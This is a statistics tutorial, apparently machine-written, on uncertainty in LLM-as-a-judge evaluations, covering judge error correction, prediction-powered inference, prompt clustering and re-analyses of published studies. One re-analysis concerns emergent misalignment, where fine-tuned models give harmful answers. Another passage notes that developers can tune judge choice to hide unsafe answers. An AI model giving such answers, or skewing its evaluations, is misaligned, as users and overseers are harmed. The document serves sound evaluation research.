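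Arm A's rate barely changes because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In 100 responses, this judge would miss about two true cases and add between one and two false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors cancel exactly when the true rate is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one sixth for this judge. The judged rate is too high when the true rate is below one sixth and too low when it is above.

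If sensitivity and specificity are known, the evaluator can apply the formula to both ends of an interval without changing its coverage. Arm A's prompt-unit bound becomes about [0.04, 0.56], which is wider than the uncorrected bound because the formula divides the width by 0.88.

### Rare behaviours and false alarms

When a behaviour is rare, nearly all responses are ones on which the judge can raise a false alarm. With a true rate of 1%, the assumed judge reports 2.9%, and more than two thirds of its yes marks are wrong. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on the judge:

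| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate if 0.20 is observed | Corrected rate if 0.02 is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.213 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.241 | 0.013 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.176 | below 0 |

When the observed rate is 0.02, lowering the judge's sensitivity by ten points barely changes the corrected rate, but lowering its specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the corrected rate to zero. A small error in specificity changes the corrected rate by (1 − p)/J times the error, and a small error in sensitivity changes it by p/J times the error, where p is the true rate and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. At a true rate of 2%, an error in specificity therefore has 49 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity.

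When the judge marks no responses, its sensitivity becomes the main concern. False alarms can only raise the judged rate, so p is at most the judged rate divided by the sensitivity, whatever the specificity. With no hits on ten prompts, the upper limit on p rises from 0.31 to 0.34 if the sensitivity is 0.90, and to 0.62 if it is 0.50. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is safe should therefore test the judge on responses that clearly show the behaviour, even if the model under test never produced one.

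### Uncertainty in the calibration labels

Evaluators rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so they estimate them from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge is right on 45 of 50 responses that show the behaviour and on 147 of 150 that don't. The estimates are again 0.90 and 0.98, but the 95% interval for the specificity runs from 0.94 to 0.996. An observed rate of 0.03 would correct to 0 if the specificity were 0.94 and to 0.029 if it were 0.996.

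Lee and colleagues combine the two sources of uncertainty in one formula. Let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of calibration responses with and without the behaviour, and let q₁ and q₀ be the sensitivity and specificity. Then

(standard error)² = [V + (1 − p)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + p² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

Lee and colleagues use the variance of a judged rate from independent responses as V. When responses cluster by prompt, V should be the squared standard error computed from the prompt means. Lee and colleagues also add a success and a failure to each calibration count before computing the interval, which improves its coverage in small samples.

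For arm A, including the uncertainty from the 200 calibration labels raises the standard error of the corrected rate only from 0.103 to 0.104, because the choice of ten prompts contributes far more uncertainty. The labels account for a larger share of the variance in a large evaluation of a rare behaviour. With one response to each of 500 prompts and a judged rate of 0.03, including their uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.009 to 0.016, and about two thirds of the variance comes from the 150 labels used to estimate specificity.

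Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing the labels between responses with and without the behaviour. In the 500-prompt example, it assigns about 14 times as many labels to responses without the behaviour as to those with it. The rule uses the judged rate in place of the true rate, which is a poor substitute here. Minimising the formula directly gives a ratio of about 41.

The formula treats the calibration labels as independent, but judge errors can also cluster by prompt. A judge that misreads a fictional scenario will probably misjudge most of the responses to it. If the 150 labels came from 15 prompts with ten responses each, and errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The labels would then be worth about 27 independent ones, and the standard error in the 500-prompt example would double again, to 0.031. Labeling a few responses to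 each of many prompts reduces this problem, and computing the variance of the judge's errors by prompt accounts for the clustering that remains. If the calibration responses come from the evaluated prompts, the evaluator can run a cluster bootstrap that draws whole prompts, with their marks and labels, and repeats the full correction for each draw.

### Coverage of the corrected intervals

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels. Their corrected 95% interval had coverage close to 95% at every true rate they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never covered the true rate, except near the rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel. On data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates covered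 the true rates in 95% to 99% of random splits.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for the Rogan-Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena data, using two judges and 90% intervals. The uncorrected intervals had good coverage for some comparisons and 0% coverage for others. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always covered the true win rate, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The correction divides by J, which was estimated at only 0.14 to 0.46 for these weak judges, and each comparison had only 40 to 50 calibration labels.

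Correcting for the judge's errors can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and using only human labels. Suppose people label a random sample of responses, 1% of which show the behaviour. Using those labels to correct the assumed judge gives about 2.6 times the variance of averaging the labels, even with unlimited judged responses. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this correction to be more precise than human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

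### Prediction-powered inference with whole prompts labelled

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. It estimates the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. When people label whole prompts, the procedure is:

1. Have the judge mark every response to every prompt.
2. Choose n prompts at random and have people label all their responses.
3. For each labelled prompt, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate.
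4. Average the judge's rates over the other N prompts and add the average difference from step 3.

The two averages come from different prompts, so their variances add:

(standard error)² = (variance of the judge's rates)/N + (variance of the differences)/n

Suppose people label 20 of 100 prompts. Let the human and judge rates each have arm A's variance of 0.082 across prompts, and let their differences have a variance of 0.01. The standard error is 0.064 with the human labels alone and 0.039 with the combined estimate. The combined estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the average difference includes the judge's mistakes.

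PPI++ refines the procedure above by multiplying all the judge's marks by a weight λ, which the evaluator chooses to minimise the variance. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original procedure. Here the best value is about 0.75, and the standard error falls to 0.035. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, PPI++ had near-nominal coverage with intervals only 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

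The gain depends on how common the behaviour is. With independent responses and unlimited judging, the assumed judge would let PPI++ cut the variance of the human-label estimate by 79% at a true rate of 20%, but only by 27% at a rate of 1%. At the lower rate, most of the judge's yes marks are false alarms, so they are a poor guide to which responses are true cases.

Labelling whole prompts is simple but wasteful, since responses to one prompt resemble each other. Labelling a few responses to every prompt is more precise, but the labelled and unlabelled responses then share prompts and are no longer independent. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a standard error that allows for this. For each cluster, let e be the sum of (label − estimate) over its labelled responses. Let z be the sum of (mark − average mark) over its labelled responses, minus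 n/N times the same sum over its unlabelled ones, where n and N now count responses. Then

(standard error)² = Σ over clusters (e − λz)²/n²

Like Miller's clustered standard error, this adds everything up within a cluster before squaring.

Broska and Howes tested the formula on Japanese television news, estimating how often the prime minister was on screen. Face recognition software took the place of the judge, and each broadcast was a cluster of video frames. The software's errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.50 within broadcasts. In 2,500 repeated samples at each of several labelling rates, 95% intervals that ignored the clustering covered the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals that accounted for it covered the true value 93% to 95% of the time, except when people labelled 5% of the broadcasts in full, where coverage was 88%. That 5% was about 113 broadcasts, and most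 evaluators have far fewer labelled prompts. Broadcasts varied greatly in length, which probably lowered coverage, but an evaluator with 10 or 20 labelled prompts should at least use a t multiplier. At the same labelling rate, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading the labels over all broadcasts.

If people and the judge agree on every response to ten labelled prompts, all the differences are 0 and so is their variance, which means the interval doesn't account for judge errors on other prompts. The any-hit argument from the section on conservative intervals gives a conservative upper limit of 0.31 for the average rate of disagreement in the population.

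*Clustered data*, a guide to the Python package glide, gives an example in which the benefit is modest. In its simulated data, 10% of the turns in 800 conversations contain a false statement, and people label 40 of the conversations.

| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 800 conversations | 3.9% | [3.2%, 4.5%] |
| People only, 40 conversations | 8.3% | [4.2%, 12.3%] |
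| Both, with clustered PPI++ | 8.4% | [4.8%, 12.1%] |

The interval computed from the judge's marks alone is narrow but wrong. Adding 8,000 judge marks to the 40 human-labelled conversations makes the interval from the human labels only about 10% narrower, so nearly all the information comes from those 40 conversations.

### What resampling prompts can and can't reveal

A judge may give different answers when it marks the same response twice. This adds noise to each prompt's observed rate, just as the randomness of the model's responses does. The standard error of the prompt means and the cluster bootstrap already include this noise, but they don't correct any bias the errors cause. If a judge marks a random 2% of harmless responses "yes", a true rate of 0 becomes a judged rate of 0.02 on average.

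Resampling can't reveal an error that affects all prompts alike. Suppose the judge counts every mention of a drug dose as dangerous medical advice. Every bootstrap sample contains marks from that same judge, so the error shifts the whole interval without changing its width. An evaluation with one judge can't show how another judge's marks would differ.

Solomon Messing measured how much marks vary between judges in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Four models answered 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three judge models then marked 141 of the answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judge's instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, giving 50,760 marks. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 43.9% of the variance. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%,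 and temperature had a negligible effect. Disagreement made up 61% of the variance when the judges were three leading commercial models, so it was not due to one weak judge.

By Messing's formulas, this largest component shrinks as the number of answers grows. It also shows up in the spread between answers, so a prompt-based standard error largely reflects it. The judge's overall strictness and the wording of the instructions, including how a particular judge reacts to a particular wording, are a greater threat to an interval because their effects don't shrink. Intervals that ignored variance from the choice of judge and wording had 80% coverage for the safety marks and 49% for ratings of political ideology, compared with 93% when Messing included it.

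The choice of judge and instructions also lets a developer pick a favourable result. In a simulation based on the safety data, trying ten configurations and reporting the best one improved the score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges marked only 6% of answers unsafe on average, so a shift of that size could hide most of the problem. An evaluator should commit to a judge and its instructions before seeing any results.

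Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, but this takes nine times as many judgments. Messing also notes that averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. The exact percentages are also fragile. Judges agreed on most answers, so the 43.9% depends on a few borderline cases, and it becomes 87% on a logistic scale. The statistical model includes a term for each answer but none for the prompt that up to four answers share, so it may understate the uncertainty for new prompts.

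### Errors that differ between arms

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, its errors shrink any true difference between the arms but don't create a false one. The judged difference is the true difference multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With J at about 0.88, the judged difference of 12 points between arms A and B would correspond to a true difference of 13.6 points in behaviour. A permutation test remains valid but loses some power.

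If the judge treats the arms differently, their judged rates can differ even when the behaviour is equally common in both. This can happen, for example, when one arm writes longer answers and the judge tends to see harm in long answers. Suppose both arms truly show the behaviour 10% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 in both, but its specificity is 0.98 in one arm and 0.93 in the other. The judged rates are then 0.108 and 0.153. With enough responses, the second arm will have the higher judged rate on every prompt where harmless answers occur, and a sign-flip test on ten such prompts will give p = 0.002. The judged rates do differ, but the true rates are the same, so collecting more responses or prompts only makes the false conclusion that the behaviour differs look more certain.

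Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real results. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judge models marked the answers right or wrong without correction. The official answers show the true difference in accuracy:

| Subject | True difference, Gemma minus Qwen | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
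|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 [−0.078, −0.016] | −0.038 [−0.070, −0.007] |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 [−0.173, −0.079] | −0.115 [−0.165, −0.063] |

In mathematics the models were equally accurate, yet both judges' intervals for the difference exclude 0. In biology both judges favoured the less accurate model. Agreement between the judges therefore doesn't protect against this kind of error.

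Correcting both models with one shared calibration set made the estimated difference between them less accurate. For biology with Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was −0.330, further from the truth than the difference in raw marks. The judge's J was about 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and a small J magnifies the error that arises when the shared calibration doesn't fit a particular model.

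Lee and colleagues defend reusing calibration labels because the Rogan-Gladen correction, unlike prediction-powered inference, remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the evaluation. But the argument requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, and that assumption failed badly in Fiedler's biology data. Fiedler also proves that prediction-powered inference needs the same assumption when it uses labels from another model, since the only weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns the method into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

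Separate labels for each model worked better. With them, PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.009 [−0.084, 0.059] for mathematics under Mistral Large. For biology, it got the sign right but overestimated the difference at 0.149 [0.059, 0.237], and the interval still missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two as warning signs. Equal values of J are not enough to justify a shared calibration set. If the judge's sensitivity is five points higher for one model and its specificity five points lower, J is the same for both, but two models with the same true rate would get judged rates five points apart. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

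An evaluator can also calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between arms to explain a result. If arm A's specificity is 0.98 and sensitivity is 0.90 in both arms, arm B's specificity would have to be about 0.83 for the two arms to have the same true rate. About 14 of arm B's 32 marked responses would then be false alarms, compared with one or two if its specificity were also 0.98. The true rates could also be equal if the judge's sensitivity in arm A were only 0.55, and about 15 of arm A's 80 unmarked responses would then be missed cases instead of about two. People can check both explanations by reading those 112 responses, preferably without knowing which arm each came from.

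## Published evaluations re-examined

Nadaf's single-author preprint describes its counts in enough detail for readers to recompute many of its intervals. The preprint is about emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it largely disappears when the training data present the same code as material for a security course. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and fine-tunes of it.

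A response counts as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In one arm of 2,100 responses, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, and more than four fifths of the responses got either 20 or 30. An alignment threshold of "30 or below" would have given a much higher rate, and none of the intervals that follow account for the choice of threshold.

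### Rates from 52 prompts

Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, which reduces the sample size from 5,200 responses to 8 prompts in one part of the study, from 2,100 to 83 in another, and from 670 to 52 in a third. The 5,200 responses come from 13 arms of 400 each, so each prompt has 50 responses per arm.

The third part compares models trained on bad data from one, two or four domains (code, medicine, finance and extreme sports). Nadaf kept only each model's overall rate there, so the published intervals are prompt-unit bounds, and the Wilson formula with n = 52 reproduces them:

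| Training data | Judged rate | As 670 independent responses | As 52 prompts (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on finance | 0.299 | [0.27, 0.33] | [0.19, 0.43] |
| Bad code and finance | 0.410 | [0.37, 0.45] | [0.29, 0.55] |
| Bad data from all four domains | 0.269 | [0.24, 0.30] | [0.17, 0.40] |
| Harmless data from four domains | 0.010 | [0.005, 0.021] | [0.001, 0.087] |
| A control labelled "benign last" | 0 | [0, 0.006] | [0, 0.069] |

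The intervals for the bad and harmless four-domain mixtures do not overlap under either method. The comparison of two bad domains with four depends on the method. If the 670 responses were independent, the code-and-finance model would be clearly worse than the four-domain model, but the intervals overlap widely when the prompt is the unit of analysis.

Nadaf concludes that the judge can't distinguish between these two models. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because both models answered the same prompts. An unpaired z-test with 52 prompts per arm gives p = 0.12. If the two models' prompt rates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be less than half as large, and p would be below 0.001. A sign-flip test would settle the question, but it requires the marks, which Nadaf didn't keep.

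The four-domain model's interval starts at 0.167, so Nadaf is wrong to write that it contains 0.154, the average rate of the four single-domain models. The conclusion that the four-domain rate isn't reliably higher may still be right, since that average is also uncertain. The preprint reports p = 0.15 for the comparison, which matches an unpaired z-test with 52 prompts on each side. That test is probably too cautious because the models were tested on the same prompts.

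### Are the published intervals conservative?

Nadaf calls the prompt-unit interval a conservative bound, but the rates weight every response equally, so unequal numbers of responses per prompt reduce the effective number of prompts. The 670 responses came from 134 rows with five responses each, and the 52 prompts seem to have had between one and three rows. The formula for unequal cluster sizes gives an effective number between 47 and 50. With 47, the finance model's interval becomes [0.19, 0.44], so ignoring the unequal numbers hardly matters.

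Paraphrases could matter more, because some seem to have been counted as separate clusters even though Nadaf defines a cluster as a prompt together with its paraphrases. The wider battery of 75 prompts includes the eight questions from Betley and colleagues and handwritten paraphrases of six of them. A breakdown by category lists five clusters for each of those six questions, which fits one original and four paraphrases. If that is right, the 75 prompts contain only 51 separate questions. The 83 clusters in the second part of the study cover the same 51, because that total adds the eight original questions to the 75 prompts, which already include them.

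The 52 prompts are the 75 minus any that were close to the training topics. The preprint doesn't list the remaining paraphrases. If five of the six groups remained complete, and paraphrases of one question always got the same marks, the effective number of prompts would be about 18. The finance model's interval would then be [0.14, 0.53]. The intervals for the bad and harmless four-domain mixtures would overlap slightly, although an unpaired z-test would still give p = 0.02.

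This is a worst case, and the actual clustering seems to be weaker. We can estimate it from the second part of the study, where Nadaf kept the marks. The fine-tuned model there had a prompt-weighted rate of 0.277, with a cluster bootstrap interval of [0.213, 0.346]:

1. The interval's width implies a standard error of 0.034.
2. With 83 prompts, this implies a variance between the observed prompt rates of 0.094.
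3. Dividing by 0.277 × 0.723 gives 0.47.
4. Most prompts had only 12 responses, so some of this variance is response noise. Removing it leaves a ρ of about 0.43.

The 2,100 responses therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 176 independent responses would. If ρ is similar in the 52-prompt part and the prompts are separate questions, the published intervals for that part are about 1.45 times as wide as necessary.

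The same bound applies to Betley and colleagues' rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 others. With equal numbers of responses per question, the intervals are [0.05, 0.55] and [0.02, 0.17], so we can learn little from eight questions about how common the behaviour is in general.

### No misaligned responses

Before any fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 responses to the eight questions. Nadaf reports a bootstrap interval of [0, 0]. This is too narrow for either target:

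- For those eight questions, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit from 400 responses is 0.009.
- For a population of similar questions, the Wilson upper limit with n = 8 is 0.32, and the exact limit is 0.37.

The preprint's main result also includes a rate of zero. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that appeared to carry the misaligned persona, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. The rate fell from 27.7% to 0% of 2,100 responses, again with a published interval of [0, 0]. For new prompts, the exact upper limit is 4.3% with 83 clusters and 7.0% with 51 separate questions. Both are far below 27.7%, so the effect is clear, but the treated model could still misbehave on a few per cent of prompts.

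For the fixed battery, the upper limit is 0.2% for the response-weighted rate and 0.4% for the prompt-weighted rate. The prompt-weighted limit is higher because most prompts had only 12 responses, while the eight core questions had 150 each.

### Results that depend on the unit

The choice between rows and prompts changes one test result from significant to not significant. Nadaf tried to reduce misalignment by blocking certain changes to the model's weights during training. The outcome was a log-probability margin, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to a misaligned answer and an aligned one. A rule fixed before the experiment required the margin to fall with p below 0.05.

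| Unit | Number | Change in margin | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row (one pair of answers) | 195 | −0.541 | 0.033 |
| Prompt | 75 | −0.647 | 0.052 |

With prompts as the unit of analysis, the estimated effect is larger, but the p-value of 0.052 is above the threshold. The appendix on this experiment still counts the rule as met, although Nadaf uses prompts as the unit elsewhere and reports both p-values in the main text. P-values of 0.033 and 0.052 are similar in strength as evidence. The larger problem is that each arm was a single training run, so neither p-value accounts for differences between runs.

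An equivalence claim also fails at the prompt level. An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter by requiring the whole interval to lie within a band fixed in advance. Nadaf deleted a direction associated with misalignment from the model's weights and tested whether this reduced the margin for misaligned answers more than it reduced the model's ability to write bad characters on request. The interval computed from rows, [−0.33, 0.14], lay within the band of ±0.4 standard deviations.

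For one measure, the rows were 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts. For the other, they were 24 items in five framings each. When prompts and items are the units of analysis, the confidence interval extends beyond the equivalence band. With rows as units, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.335 standard deviations. With 75 units instead of 195, it would be about 0.54, which is outside the band. The main text therefore reports only that there was no significant difference, but a table caption in the appendix still calls the finding an equivalence result.

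The choice of unit can also change the estimate. In the 83-prompt part, the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate was 0.230 averaged over responses and 0.277 averaged over prompts. The eight core questions supplied 1,200 of the 2,100 responses, so the two averages imply a rate of about 0.19 on the core questions and 0.29 on the wider battery. One likely reason for the gap is that Nadaf built the wider battery from prompts that had produced misaligned answers in earlier fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues found a higher rate on the eight selected questions than on their comparison questions, so whether the rate on these eight is relatively high or low depends on the comparison set.

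With prompts as the unit of analysis, the bound is [0.19, 0.38] for the prompt-weighted rate and [0.11, 0.43] for the response-weighted rate, which has an effective number of only 23 prompts.

The rate also depends on which answers count as unrelated to the training topic. In another experiment, the same 700 responses gave a rate of 0.454 by prompt, 0.504 by response, and 0.583 by response when answers on the training topic were included.

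### Three training runs per recipe

Nadaf also trained three models on insecure code and three on the same code framed as educational. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with the insecure framing, but here the order was reversed. Each model gave 400 responses to the eight core questions at the end of training:

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
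| Insecure code | 21 | 17 | 9 | 47 of 1,200 |
| Educational framing | 24 | 32 | 31 | 87 of 1,200 |

Every educational run had more misaligned answers than every insecure run. How strong this evidence is depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test | p |
|---|---|---|
| These six models differ on these eight questions | pooled z-test | 0.0004 |
| The recipes differ on these eight questions | label permutation of runs | 0.10 |
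| The recipes differ on these eight questions | Welch's t-test on runs | 0.04 |
| These six models differ on new questions | sign-flip over questions | at least 0.0625 |

The permutation test of runs gives the lowest p-value possible when comparing three runs with three, but that is still above 0.05. The sign-flip test can't reach 0.05 either, because three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer from any model, so at most five differences are nonzero.

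Runs of the same recipe vary about as much as response noise alone would make them, so training randomness may add little here. If so, the reversal on these eight questions is probably real. But three runs are too few to establish that, and Nadaf says only that the original order is absent and "if anything reversed".

The main result, the fall from 27.7% to 0%, has the same limit because it compares only three runs with the projection and three without. The published p-value of 0.0017, after Holm's correction, comes from flipping the signs of the per-prompt differences, so it applies to these trained models and not to the training method.

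Nadaf also ran the comparison with twice as much training and with a second training set, apparently with one run per arm. The treated runs had rates of 0.02% and 0%, and the untreated runs were above 25%. Permuting labels only within each of the three setups gives 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 arrangements. If all untreated runs in the first setup had rates above 0, as seems nearly certain, the data are as extreme as possible and p = 2/80 = 0.025. Repeating a comparison under slightly different conditions can therefore strengthen a claim about a method, even when each condition has one run per arm.

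### Deployment tasks in 14 families

FDE-Bench tests whether language models can turn application code into a working deployment. Ding and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each of 136 tasks and scored the attempts with automatic checks rather than a judge. The tasks fall into 14 families, such as repairing failed builds or setting up alerts.

Comparisons between models use a test that flips the signs of whole families. With 14 families there are 16,384 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.00012. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72, which gave p = 0.0015. If the test listed every pattern, 24 of them were at least as extreme as the data. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, and comparing it with Gemini 3.6 Flash gave p = 0.59.

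Seven models allow 21 pairwise comparisons. Holm's strictest threshold for 21 tests is 0.0024, so the p-value of 0.0015 would remain significant after correction for all of them.

The intervals for single models use a different unit. Ding and colleagues compute Wilson intervals from 136 independent tasks, although they cluster the tests because tasks within a family share structure. The families have between 3 and 18 tasks, so the effective number of families is 11.8. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, which solved 75.0%, the possible intervals are:

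| Assumption | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 136 independent tasks (published) | [0.67, 0.82] |
| ρ = 0.1 within families | [0.63, 0.84] |
| Tasks within a family fully alike | [0.46, 0.91] |

The published interval is reasonable if every future version of the benchmark will have the same 14 families in the same proportions. For a claim about new kinds of deployment task, the second row is more realistic, though I assumed its ρ of 0.1 because the paper doesn't report one. The last row is too pessimistic to be useful. Its interval also overlaps heavily with the corresponding one for Flash-Lite, [0.27, 0.77], although the paired test shows a clear difference between the two models.

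A smaller comparison had one engineer direct Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 tasks. The engineer solved 23 and the model alone solved 18. Their outcomes differed on seven tasks, of which the engineer solved six, for a sign-test p-value of 0.125. Even if the engineer had solved all seven (p = 0.016), the result would have supported a claim about this engineer only, because a claim about engineers in general requires testing several.

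### A judge tested on 500 scenarios

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether judges reach the same verdict when they see a whole set of rules as when they see the rules one at a time. Six judge models assessed 500 scenarios against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published model specification, with each call repeated five times. A judge counts as inconsistent on a scenario if its verdict on the whole set differs from the verdict implied by its separate judgments of the rules.

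The bootstrap intervals resample scenarios, so each scenario's five repeats stay together. With this many scenarios, the margin of error at a rate of 50% is at most 4.4 percentage points if all five repeats always agree, and 2.0 points if they are independent. By comparison, Nadaf's 52 prompts give margins of 12 to 13 points for rates around 30%.

Liao and colleagues also compared three ways of instructing the judge to apply the rules. They tested 18 comparisons (three pairs of instructions for each of six judges) with Fisher's randomization test and Holm's correction. The sign-flip form of that test, with scenarios as units, suits such paired data. Thirteen of the comparisons were significant, but not all in the same direction. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

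A separate analysis compared how often judges found each rule violated when they saw it alone and when they saw it with the others. After Holm's correction within each judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules differed significantly, depending on the judge. In most of these cases, the judge found fewer violations when it saw all the rules. With 57 tests, Holm's strictest threshold is 0.00088, and a randomization test using the add-one correction needs at least 1,139 random rearrangements to reach it.

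The clustering is sound, but it doesn't remove a possible bias in the inconsistency rate. That rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Liao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the way surrounding rules change a judge's interpretation, but chance errors could explain part of the rise, because a single false alarm among the separate judgments makes their combined verdict a violation. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate calls, and these errors were independent, 2% of harmless scenarios would have at least one false alarm with two rules, and 44% with 57. Testing more scenarios would make the estimated rate more precise without reducing this bias. The comparison of single rules is stronger evidence for leniency because it doesn't combine 57 chances of error into one verdict.

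### A ranking based on 22 prompts

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, checked how well a small evaluation supported its own ranking. Eight models extracted the structure of a prompt several times, and the score was the average overlap between repeated outputs, from 0 to 1. This score isn't a judged rate, but the responses still cluster by prompt. The study used 22 prompts, and not every model completed all of them.

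Sarkar drew whole prompts with replacement, scored every model on the same draw and re-ranked the models. The lowest-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the draws, and the second lowest kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in 68%, and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. An evaluator can add this check to any ranking of judged rates, since it needs only each model's rate on each prompt.

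Even 68% may be too optimistic for the top model, which completed only three prompts. It scored 0.96, with a bootstrap interval of [0.89, 1.00]. A bootstrap sample of three prompts has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of containing only the lowest-scoring prompt. Because this is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile is that prompt's score. The same applies to the highest-scoring prompt, so the interval is the range of the three observed scores. A t interval would start at about 0.8.

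Sarkar also found a score gap that came entirely from comparing different prompts. Two versions of the MiniMax model scored 0.96 and 0.70 in the ranking, but they shared only two prompts, and both scored 1.00 on each.
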